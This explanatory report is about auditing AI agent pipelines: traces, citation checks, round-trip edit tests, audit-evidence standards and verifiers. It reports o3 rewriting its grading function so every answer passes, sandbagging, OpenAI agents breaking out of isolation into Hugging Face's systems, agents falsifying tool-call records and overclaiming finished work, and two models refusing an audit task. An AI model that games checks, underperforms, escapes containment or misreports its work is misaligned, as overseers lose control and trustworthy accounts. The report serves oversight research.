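A short table is enough for three claims. For a leaflet with 60 statements and 40 sources, it helps to store the links as a graph in which each claim points to the tool results behind it and each result points to its source. Smyth and colleagues cite *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) as a recent system that audits agents with such claim-to-evidence graphs.

For the bank, one path through the graph might be:

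> Leaflet: "The account pays 4%" → research notes: "rate: 4%" → tool result: "4% for new customers, for twelve months" → source 12

A program could list every statement that has no path to a source. A person who followed the path from a statement to its source would see that the notes dropped the twelve-month limit. The path would also help the bank find the step at fault.

Even when a claim is linked to evidence, an auditor has to compare the two to see whether the evidence supports the claim, since models often attach citations to answers that came from memory. If the agent made the links itself, they are also claims the auditor has to check.

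### Reading traces automatically

Matching claims to tool calls is one form of log analysis, the systematic study of what an agent received, did and produced. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that pass-or-fail scores are misleading without it. Using logs from a benchmark in which agents play an airline's customer-service staff, they found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as instructions that contradicted the expected answer. When they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent got right five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some rise was likely, because they had first looked at tasks that nearly every agent failed.

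The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. For example, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in when a simulated customer pressed for a refund or upgrade that the airline's policy did not allow.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that the purpose of an evaluation is to predict what the agent will do next time. They are replying to the objection that only results matter, so the bank might not care whether the agent read all 40 sources if the leaflet is correct. An agent that got this leaflet right without reading the rate table will probably be wrong when a rate changes.

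They also consider the objection that the logs are too long for people to read, so an AI must read them, and then somebody has to check that AI. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring it. They also recommend that people check a sample of the AI's labels, using logs that weren't used to write its instructions.

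A simple program can do some of this work without a language model. Tool calls have a fixed format, so a program can reliably identify which of the 40 sources the research agent opened. The bank needs a model only to interpret claims such as "rate confirmed", because a keyword search can miss claims that are worded differently. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find runs in which an agent had refused a task, but missed many refusals because the models used other words.

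Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to read some logs themselves before automating anything. They suggest including runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps. For the bank, that would be a run that approved 60 statements after three tool calls.

### What AI auditors find and miss

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested five models as auditors on traces that people had already labelled. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had collected the traces from agents working on its benchmarks. In some traces the agent was reward hacking (cheating to get a better score), and in others it was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability).

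With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (about 98%, according to news reports in November 2026) and around 80% of the sandbagging. Some cases were easy. All the auditors caught one in which OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass, and explained the plan in its reasoning. The sandbagging was mostly artificial, because METR had typically told a model to underperform and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the audit.

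In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They left about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long. METR investigated the incident and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the evidence, but warned that its analysts may have made errors it did not catch. One of the models it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to accept an agent's account of events without question. Such an auditor would be least useful when an agent confidently describes work it did not do.

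An auditor that reads one trace at a time can also miss some failures because, as Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, they are visible only when several traces are compared. If the compliance agent gives the same paragraph of reasons for 30 different leaflets, each trace may look fine by itself.

### Why most alarms are false when faults are rare

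Even a 5% false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because it applies to every sound trace and sound traces may be far more common than faulty ones. The share of faulty traces varies widely. In OverclaimBench, 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report. Zhang used a language model to judge thousands of real coding sessions and found severe overselling, which includes false claims of completed work, in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of sessions from Transluce, Zhang's own research lab. Most of these sessions had nothing like OverclaimBench's demanding design, and Zhang's figures leave out milder cases.

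For each of these rates, the table shows what an auditor with a 98% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would report on 10,000 traces. The 98% figure is the catch rate for reward hacking and may be too high for other faults.

| Share of traces with the fault | Faulty traces | Faults caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5,500 | 5,390 | 225 | 4% |
| 1.8% | 180 | 176 | 491 | 74% |
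| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 500 | 98% |

The auditor is equally good in every row. If a compliance officer needs ten minutes to investigate each alarm, she would spend 85 hours finding the ten faults in the last row.

Bayes' rule applies here to alarms, as it did earlier to passes. If *b* is the share of traces that have the fault, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, most alarms are genuine only if *cb* is larger than *f*(1 − *b*). When faults are rare and the auditor catches nearly all of them, the false-alarm rate must be lower than the share of faulty traces. If 1.8% of traces are faulty, a 5% false-alarm rate is nearly three times too high. Making the auditor flag fewer traces reduces false alarms, but it will then miss more real faults.

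The same problem could affect Zhang's 1.8%, since wrongly flagging 1% of sessions would account for about half of it. Zhang refined the judge's instructions to avoid false alarms about severe cases. The judge flagged only 0.1% of the Transluce sessions, so it raised false alarms about at most 0.1% of them, which is some evidence that the refinement worked.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common a fault is. An estimate is possible because the expected false alarms can be subtracted:

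b = (share of traces flagged − f) / (c − f)

In the middle row of the table, the auditor flags 667 of 10,000 traces, or 6.67%. The formula estimates the share of faulty traces as (0.0667 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05), or 1.8%, even though nobody has established which of the 667 are faulty. This estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate *f*. If the true rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same 667 alarms would imply that 2.8% of traces are faulty, and if it were 6%, only 0.7%. To measure *f* precisely enough, the bank would have to run the auditor on many traces that people have found to be sound.

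For a single leaflet, the bank should start with the claims a program can check. For example, a program can look up whether text from source 17 appears in a tool result, which should cause few false alarms if the trace is complete. A model can then check the remaining claims, and a person can investigate any it flags.

### Who wrote the trace

A trace is evidence of what an agent did only if the agent could not have written or altered it. Smyth and colleagues cite a real incident in which agents falsified records of their own tool calls.

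An ordinary trace contains both what the agent writes, such as its reasoning, progress notes and final report, and the tool results that the surrounding software records. A line in the agent's notes such as "source 17: read" is still only the agent's claim, even if it has a timestamp. ProReviewer's log also consists of claims, and it sometimes contained errors about the paper under review.

The bank's orchestrator should therefore record each tool result as it arrives and store it where none of the agents can edit or delete it. The agents should also have read-only copies of the sources, because an agent that can change a source can make it agree with the notes. Before the run, the bank can compute a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) for each source. Lei and Lei published hashes of the files they inspected so anyone repeating their checks could confirm they had the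 same versions.

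## Checking research and drafting against their own inputs

A complete trace shows which sources the research agent opened, but the agent may still have misread them or overlooked the one that mattered. To check a research or drafting step, an auditor has to compare what the agent wrote with what it received.

### Four questions about a source

For each fact in the research notes, the auditor needs to know whether the cited source exists, supports the notes' claim, and is reliable on that point, and whether the agent left out contrary evidence. A program can do some of this work, but a person or a language model has to do the rest.

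| Question | What a program can do | What needs reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look up its address, title, authors and date | References that mix real and false details |
| Does it say what the notes claim? | Search its text for a quotation or figure | Whether the passage supports the claim |
| Is it reliable on this point? | Compare its publisher and date with an approved list | Whether the publisher is in a position to know |
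| Did the agent leave out contrary evidence? | List sources the agent opened but did not cite | Whether any of them disagrees with the notes |

A reference can mix real and false details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education papers, gives an example with a real title and the correct conference, but all the listed authors were wrong and no paper in the proceedings started on the page given. A program that searched only for the title would have accepted it.

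### How often citations fail

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems gave as citations. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the addresses did not work. They then looked for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They assumed a page had gone offline if the archive had a copy, and counted the address as invented if it did not. By this measure, 3–13% of all addresses were invented.

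Two of the ten were deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Together they invented 10.7% of their addresses, while the models that ran a single search invented 4.8%. Google's agent accounts for the whole difference, because it invented 13.3% and OpenAI's invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but this is doubtful because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented and raise the rates.

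Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a small program for testing addresses, the share of dead links fell from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, although the paper reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses were probably invented. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged. The program also couldn't classify 10–20% of addresses, mostly because websites block automated visitors.

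A working link may still lead to the wrong source. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) studied agents that answered open biomedical questions using research databases. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations did not exist. Of the rest, 15.9% did not support the claim according to one AI judge, and 10.6% according to another. In one case, an agent wrote that a vaccine remained about 91% effective, which was roughly right, and named the correct trial, but cited a real article about eye disease.

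Such low rates of invented references probably depend on the field and the tools. Jeong mentions a study of mathematical writing in which almost 54% of references were invented. *BizSage* (2026), which tested research agents on business topics, found very few invented citations, but about 40% of one system's valid citations came from unrelated fields. For comparison, *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports estimated rates of invented references between 0.2% and 1.9% for papers published in 2025 in four large collections.

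The rates are higher on hard questions. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six deep-research agents in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* and found that 10–15% of the agents' claims were unsupported by anything the agent had retrieved. For another 7–21%, the agent had retrieved support but cited a different document. The researchers picked 75 of the 100 questions because two other agents had done badly on them, and made the other 25 impossible to answer, so these figures would be a poor estimate for ordinary work.

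KPMG's report had the same weakness as Jeong's agents, so the bank should use a program to confirm that sources exist and spend its own reading time checking whether they support the claims. That checking is hard to delegate to AI reviewers because they miss many planted citation errors.

### Reliability and contrary evidence

A source can be real and match the notes exactly, yet still be a bad source. In one of Rao and colleagues' tests, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations led to Reddit, compared with under 1% for the other models. A Reddit post may quote a bank's rate correctly, but the bank's own rate table would be better evidence. A program can flag the post by its address. Last year's rate table would be harder to catch, because it comes from the right publisher and may carry no date.

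Contrary evidence is harder to check because the notes give no sign of what is missing. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose a measure called contradiction transparency:

contradiction transparency = conflicts the agent reported / conflicts among its sources

If the bank's sources disagree on three points and the notes mention one, the score is 1/3. To calculate it, someone has to find all the conflicts first. The score also covers only the sources the agent retrieved, so an agent that never looked for contrary evidence could get a perfect score.

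Rasheed and colleagues blame similarity search, which finds texts that resemble a query. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" returns papers that mention both, whether they confirm the effect or refute it. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that systems built on such searches can't represent contradiction. This seems too strong, because the papers usually go to a language model next, and it can detect that one of them disagrees.

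Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that agents often ignore evidence they have retrieved. They grouped retrieved passages with similar content and compared small and large groups of about equal relevance. The agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. The agents also favoured what they found early, even when later searches returned more relevant material. If the 4% rate appears in 15 of the bank's sources and its twelve-month limit appears in only one, the research agent could easily drop the limit.

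The bank could have its orchestrator list every source the agent opened but did not cite, and ask a reader to check those sources for disagreement. It could also run a second search worded to find evidence against the claim, such as "4% rate ends" or "4% rate withdrawn".

### The local test

Checking every statement in a long report against hundreds of full sources is expensive, and it doesn't show which agent made a mistake. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) check each agent's output only against the input that agent received. A language model, GPT-5 mini, takes one sentence from that output and checks it in five steps.

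1. Find every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. A program confirms that each passage appears there word for word. If the passages together do not fully support the sentence, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. Identify the citations attached to each passage.
3. Set aside the passages without citations. If the remaining ones no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
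4. Identify the sentence's own citations. If it has none, the error is *uncited output*.
5. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support it, the error is *insufficient citations*. Otherwise the sentence passes.

When an agent copies a passage from a document instead of writing its own text, a single test checks whether the document supports the whole passage. A failure means the copying removed necessary context.

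To trace an error through a chain, Hirsch and colleagues start with a sentence in the final report that its cited sources do not support. They test the agent that wrote the report. If that agent passes, they move back to the agent that supplied the supporting passage and test it the same way. They stop when an agent fails or they reach an original document.

### Testing one leaflet statement

Suppose the bank's agents attach source numbers to each fact, and a program removes the numbers before printing. The draft leaflet says "The account pays 4% [12]".

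| | Drafting agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence under test | "The account pays 4% [12]" | "rate: 4% [12]" |
| Support in its inputs | "rate: 4% [12]" in the notes | "4% for new customers, for twelve months" in source 12 |
| Does the support cover the sentence? | Yes | The figure, but not an unconditional rate |
| Did the citation survive? | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Pass | Depends on how strict the judge is |

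The drafting agent passes this test. The research agent should fail, because it left out the two conditions attached to the rate. But a lenient judge would pass it, since the source does contain the figure. Hirsch and colleagues gave their judge instructions that are lenient in this way, counting a sentence as fully supported if the documents support "most information in the statement". Their test for lost context would not catch the omission either, because it applies only to copied passages.

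The bank could fix this by also having the judge list every condition that the supporting passage puts on the fact and check whether each one is still in the sentence. For source 12, the judge would list "new customers" and "twelve months" and find neither in the notes.

### Results for three systems

Hirsch and colleagues applied the test to three leading open-source deep-research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They used 20 research questions and sampled up to ten sentences per question from each type of agent. The table shows the share of sampled outputs with a mistake.

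| Agent's task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy passages from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarise one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarise all the documents from a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Plan the report | 22.0% | – | – |
| Write the first draft | – | 61.6% | – |
| Produce the final report (orchestrator) | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

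Agents that handled one document at a time did much better than agents that combined several. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the agents did not all use the same model. AI-Q, for example, used a small model for its research notes and GPT-5.2 for its final report. But TrajectoryKit used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, throughout, and that model made mistakes in 14.9% of sentences when it summarised a single page and in 50.0% when it wrote research notes. This suggests that combining sources is hard in itself.

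The next table covers the final reports.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences needing a citation that had a supporting one | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Errors that were hallucinations | 31% | 11% | 95% |

MS-Agent's low score in the first row overstates its errors. Its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader, so an accurate sentence could fail. TrajectoryKit's failures were more serious because its orchestrator repeatedly made up precise statistics and attributed them to sources that did not contain them.

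AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences, but it introduced 200 (84.7%) of the 236 errors traced in the final reports. The researcher, with a mistake rate of 70.8%, introduced 35. One reason is that many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report, while everything in the report passes through the orchestrator.

The tracing method also contributes to the orchestrator's high share of errors, because it works backwards and stops at the first agent that fails. If the researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator and never tests the researcher. The 84.7% is therefore a good guide to where a repair would first have an effect, but it probably understates how many errors began earlier. TrajectoryKit's 100% is even weaker evidence about its other agents, since its orchestrator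 failed so often that the tracing rarely got past it.

### How far to trust the test

To check the judge, Hirsch and colleagues had two people label each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The test's labels matched the people's for 76% of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 between the test and the people. It was 0.71 between the two people before the third stepped in, so even people didn't fully agree on the labels.

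With only 50 sentences, the 95% Wilson interval for the 76% runs from about 63% to 86%. This is good enough to compare agents that differ as much as AI-Q's do, but not to settle whether one leaflet statement is sound, so a person should confirm any error before the bank acts on it.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two repairs to AI-Q, each on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original passages from the sources the notes cited. The other added an instruction to the orchestrator not to use information without citations.

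| Version | Sentences with supporting citations | Citations judged correct | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Original passages instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

The gain of about five percentage points in the first column is encouraging but uncertain, because each figure has a standard error of three to four points. The evidence that the instruction changed the orchestrator's behaviour is stronger. Sentences without any citation fell from 48% to 13% of its errors. But citation problems of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so the orchestrator seems to have added citations that were often incomplete.

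Using original passages is the more attractive fix for the bank. If the research agent had been required to copy the sentence behind each fact into its notes, the drafting agent would have seen "4% for new customers, for twelve months". The notes would be longer, but the quotations for 60 statements would fill only a few pages.

### How meaning changes in drafting

Even with good notes, a drafting agent can change the meaning when it turns them into readable text.

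*It loses or changes a qualifier.* "Up to 4%" becomes "4%", or "may withdraw once a year" becomes "may withdraw". These words are easy to cut because the sentence reads better without them. In one of Hirsch and colleagues' examples, a researcher's note quoted the investment company Berkshire Hathaway as saying it "will keep" most of its major holdings, but the report said Berkshire "expects to keep" them, which is a weaker commitment. The test missed this change and flagged only a missing citation.

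*It alters a number.* A program can catch many of these errors by searching the notes for every figure in the leaflet. This would catch 4% becoming 14%, but would miss one account's rate being given to another, because both figures would be in the notes.

*It merges sources.* Suppose one source gives the new account's 4% rate and another says customers can withdraw from an older account without charge. The draft says "Earn 4% with free withdrawals". Each half has support, so a judge that allows evidence from several documents may pass the sentence, although no account offers both. A reader has to check whether the passages are about the same product. Hirsch and colleagues found a milder case in a note about the accounting firm PwC. The note said the firm would invest $1 billion in AI, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income, but cited a press release that contained only the first figure. The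 percentage came from documents the note didn't cite.

### Round-trip tests

Drafting agents also revise existing documents, and they can damage parts they were not supposed to change. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using pairs of edits in which the second reverses the first. In one pair, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result should match the original.

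The method, called a round trip, needs no answer key because the original document serves as one. Each edit takes place in a new session, so the model can't remember the original. Laban told VentureBeat that the models don't know whether an edit is a forward or a backward step. The score after *k* edits is:

score = similarity(original document, document after *k*/2 round trips)

The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation, with documents of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program for each field to compare documents by content. The recipe program ignores a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg but lowers the score if 200 g becomes 800 g.

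The results, published in April 2026, cover 19 models. The table gives the average scores for six of them, out of 100.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

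After 20 edits, the top three models had lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average for all 19 models was 50%. A short test would have missed differences like the one between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, which were level after two edits but ended almost 16 points apart.

Most of the damage came from a few bad edits, although the averages make the decline look gradual. Round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for about 80% of the total loss, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one of these in 38% of its runs. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly corrupted it, which is harder to notice. The bank should compare versions after every edit, because checking only a sample could miss the edit that did the damage.

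GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 edits on 1,000-token documents, but 59.9 on 10,000-token documents. Removing unrelated files from its input raised its main score from 71.5 to 77.8. Letting four GPT models use tools for reading, writing and running code lowered their scores by an average of six points, although Laban and colleagues say their tool setup was basic. The bank's leaflet is short, so its losses should be at the lower end, especially if the drafting agent receives only the files it needs.

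### Newer models

No public DELEGATE-52 scores seem to exist for models released since April 2026, and the old scores probably understate what current models can do. Scores were rising quickly, from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. Microsoft Research's follow-up post, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), describes the work as a controlled evaluation and clarifies what the paper does and does not claim.

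*WordEval* (2026) tests newer models on editing Microsoft Word files, checking both the requested change and the parts that should stay the same. Claude Opus 5 never produced an invalid file, but 18.4% of GPT-5.6's attempts ended with an invalid file or no file at all. Of Opus 5's 83 failures, 59 were working documents that contained errors. The main error was a change in the wrong place or one that nobody had asked for in only five of these. More often, the model had made the requested change with the wrong setting or structure. *DocOps* (2026) found that agents did substantially worse on long tasks, where they had to keep track of many steps and preserve a document's structure.

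### What a round trip can't show

A model that ignores both instructions returns the original document and gets a perfect round-trip score, so a good score does not mean that the edit was good. To see how often this happened, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 12,409 individual edits. The models had at least partly attempted 94% of them, so they rarely ignored instructions. But in 17% they made only part of the edit, which is easier to reverse, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

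A bad score doesn't show which edit caused the loss. The auditor knows only that the document changed somewhere between leaving and returning.

Errors can also cancel out. Laban and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because one random mistake would have to undo another. It seems more likely when the lost detail is one the model could guess. If the forward edit drops "for twelve months" from a savings rate, the backward edit might restore it because introductory rates often last a year. The leaflet would then look undamaged, even though the intermediate version was misleading.

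The test also requires edits that can be reversed. The bank's main drafting task is turning notes into a leaflet, which leaves things out, so nobody could rebuild the notes from the leaflet. A round trip would suit a narrower task, such as converting the leaflet into a table of rates and conditions and back. For an ordinary revision, a direct comparison is simpler. If the bank asks for two paragraphs to be shortened, a program can list every change in the rest of the document.

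Finally, the comparison at the end must be good enough to find small errors. Laban and colleagues tried replacing their custom programs with GPT-5.4 as a judge of similarity. On documents of about the right length, where errors are hard to spot, its scores correlated with the programs' scores at only 0.47. The cheaper generic methods did worse. The bank should therefore extract the rates, dates and conditions from each version of the leaflet and compare those, rather than just ask a model whether the two versions say the same thing.

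### Faithful to the wrong input

A local test assumes that the agent's inputs are correct, and a round trip assumes that the original document is correct. A step can therefore pass either test and still produce a false statement.

Hirsch and colleagues traced one such statement through AI-Q. A search tool summarised several web pages about a new US Space Force office and added that the office would share its tracking data through joint databases, which none of the pages said. The researcher repeated the claim and cited real articles from the search. The orchestrator then included a shorter version in the report, with the same citations. Both were faithful to their inputs, but the report still contained a false claim that cited reputable sources.

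Rewording can make an inherited error harder to find. In another case, the researcher invented commands for scheduling capacity on Google's cloud service and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator turned them into a vague remark about "scheduled bounds". A programmer could have looked up the original commands and found that they didn't exist, but she couldn't check the vague remark that way.

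The reverse also happens. One sentence failed the local test because parts of it appeared nowhere in the orchestrator's inputs, although the cited web page discussed some of those points. The model had probably learned them in training. The bank should still reject such a statement until someone has checked it against the source, because the agent wrote it without evidence.

The tracing for the leaflet ends at source 12. If that document is last year's rate table, every agent can copy the rate, conditions and citation correctly, and the leaflet will still advertise the wrong rate. Someone at the bank has to compare source 12 with the rate the account pays.

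## Making a compliance review show its evidence

The compliance review should compare the leaflet with the rate the account pays. Suppose the bank now sends its compliance agent the 40 sources as well as the leaflet and the 25 rules. The agent could then find the twelve-month limit, but the word "approved" would still not show whether it had checked for it. Financial auditors have the same problem when a manager signs a form confirming she has reviewed some accounts, and their profession has worked out what evidence they need besides the signature.

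### What auditors accept as evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, said in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that confirming someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. Its inspectors had found that in 46 of 309 audits (15%) the auditors had too little evidence for their opinion on a company's internal controls, and poor testing of managers' reviews was a common failing. The alert is staff guidance, not a rule, but the Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US audit firms, repeated its wording. The Center added that testing a review usually means examining the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate significant differences.

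The binding standard, PCAOB's *AS 1105*, lists several ways to obtain evidence. Four of them are useful for the leaflet.

| Kind of evidence | What the auditor does | Leaflet example |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks someone who should know | Ask the compliance agent whether it checked the rate |
| Inspection | Examines a document or record | Read the rate table and the account's terms |
| Recalculation | Checks the arithmetic | Multiply £5,000 by 4% to check a claim of £200 interest in a year |
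| Reperformance | Carries out the procedure again, independently | List the conditions on the rate without seeing the agent's list, then look for them in the leaflet |

Under the standard, an auditor can never conclude that a control works only by asking the company's staff. The international equivalent, ISA 500, is under revision, and IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) is open for comment until 15 December 2026. India's version of ISA 500, which the website TaxGuru reproduces, has a similar limit on inquiry but notes that the answers may reveal a misstatement.

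The same asymmetry applies to an AI agent. The bank should act if the compliance agent says it never opened rule 17, but it learns little if the agent says it checked all 25 rules, because agents often claim complete reviews that their traces contradict. Asking five times would not help much. PCAOB auditors are likewise not allowed to make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type.

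Recalculating a figure can also miss an error. Suppose the leaflet promises £408 of interest on £5,000 over two years. The arithmetic is right for 4% a year, since 5,000 × 1.04² is 5,408. But if the account's rate falls to 1% after twelve months, the customer earns only £252. A reviewer who repeats the leaflet's sum will confirm the wrong figure, and would need to work out the interest from the account's terms to find the error.

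Telling an agent to check its work is not much better than asking whether it did. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction with seven coding models on two benchmarks. As a standing instruction, it raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 3.3 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.9 on the other. The same instruction in the user's request changed the share by +1.2 and −1.1 points. In one run, an agent with the instruction deleted its code repository to prepare for another test. It rebuilt the repository but failed the task, which it had passed without the instruction. Adding a separate model that could open and run the work but not change it raised the share more, by 5.9–9.5 points on one benchmark and 3.9–6.6 on the other.

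### One rule, reviewed twice

Suppose the bank's rule 9 requires any advertisement that gives an interest rate to state the conditions on that rate. The leaflet reads "The account pays 4%. Terms apply." A superficial review might return:

> Rule 9: met. The leaflet states the rate clearly and tells readers that terms apply.

The agent wrote this explanation without finding out what conditions applied to the rate. The explanation describes the leaflet and sounds like a reason, but the agent could have written the same thing if the rate had no conditions or five.

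To get a genuine review, the bank splits the rule into criteria and names the evidence each one needs. The agent then records the passage it relied on.

| Criterion | Evidence needed | What the agent recorded | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the leaflet give a rate? | Leaflet | "The account pays 4%" | Yes, so the rule applies |
| Is the source for the rate current? | Dated rate table | Source 12 has no date | Not verified |
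| What conditions does the source put on the rate? | Source 12 | "4% for new customers, for twelve months" | Two conditions found |
| Does the leaflet limit the rate to new customers? | Leaflet | No such passage. The nearest is "Terms apply" | Fail |
| Does the leaflet give the twelve-month limit? | Leaflet | No such passage. The nearest is "Terms apply" | Fail |

The agent has to list the conditions from the source first, because that list determines what it looks for in the leaflet. A program can confirm that each quoted passage appears word for word in the document, and a compliance officer can read the five rows in a minute or two.

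The bank can also have a program compute the overall verdict. The leaflet fails if any criterion fails, is "not verified" if none fails but at least one is not verified, and passes otherwise. Here the leaflet fails. Once the drafting agent adds both conditions, the verdict changes to "not verified" and stays there until someone confirms that source 12 is current. An agent that could only choose between pass and fail would have had to guess about the date.

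Many rules will not apply to a particular leaflet. The agent should give a reason for each of these, because "not applicable" is otherwise an easy way to skip a rule.

Auditors prefer detailed reviews for a similar reason. A total can easily hide a false figure, just as a single "approved" can hide a missing condition. In the 2013 alert, PCAOB staff note that analyzing revenue by location or product line is normally more precise than analyzing the company's total revenue.

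### Leaving the verdict to a fixed program

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a system that checks agents' work on computing tasks. Language models fill six roles in the system, but none of them can award a pass.

1. One model lists the claims in the agent's work. Another works out from the task alone what a correct result must satisfy. It never sees the agent's work or its account of it, so the agent cannot narrow the goal to something it has already achieved.
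2. A critic attacks the list of checks. It looks for a wrong result that would pass every check and for a correct result that would fail one. If its objection still stands after several rounds of repair, the claim stays unverified.
3. Three more models handle each check. One proposes a method, one carries it out and one examines whether the evidence settles the question.
4. A fixed program combines the outcomes into a verdict.

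The program treats a check that crashed or never finished as no evidence. It also separates evidence in the agent's record from evidence in the delivered files, and never marks a final result as verified based on the record alone. In the bank's chain, a line in the research notes such as "rate: 4% (verified)" would not be enough to verify the rate.

Sun and colleagues first had the system choose the best of five recorded attempts at each of 89 tasks. It chose correctly on 80, while a verifier that used the same model to score each attempt chose correctly on 74. On 53 of the tasks, the choice did not matter because all five attempts had passed or all five had failed. On the other 36, the new system chose correctly on 30 and the verifier on 24. Even this comparison may overstate the new system's advantage, because a task counted as a success if any of the attempts tied for first place was correct.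 A verifier that gave all five attempts the same verdict would have scored 36 out of 36, and a system with a handful of possible verdicts will produce more ties than one with fine-grained scores.

A second experiment avoids this problem. An agent attempted tasks from three benchmarks with and without the verifier, which reported failed checks to the agent as it worked. The benchmarks' own tests determined which tasks the agent had solved.

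| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (software security) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

The agent tried each task only once in each condition, but the gains were all in the same direction. The verifier also made the work take about ten times as long, which might be acceptable for a leaflet that goes to thousands of customers.

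### Checks that a wrong answer would pass

The system still approved some wrong results, mainly because it had checked the agent's work against the agent's own output. In one task, the agent had to find the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. The agent got the ranking wrong, and the verifier confirmed that the answer matched that ranking. Sun and colleagues also tried a stronger model, which avoided this mistake, but both models approved a faulty database after comparing it with the agent's own repair. The bank would make the same mistake if it checked the leaflet's rate against the research notes.

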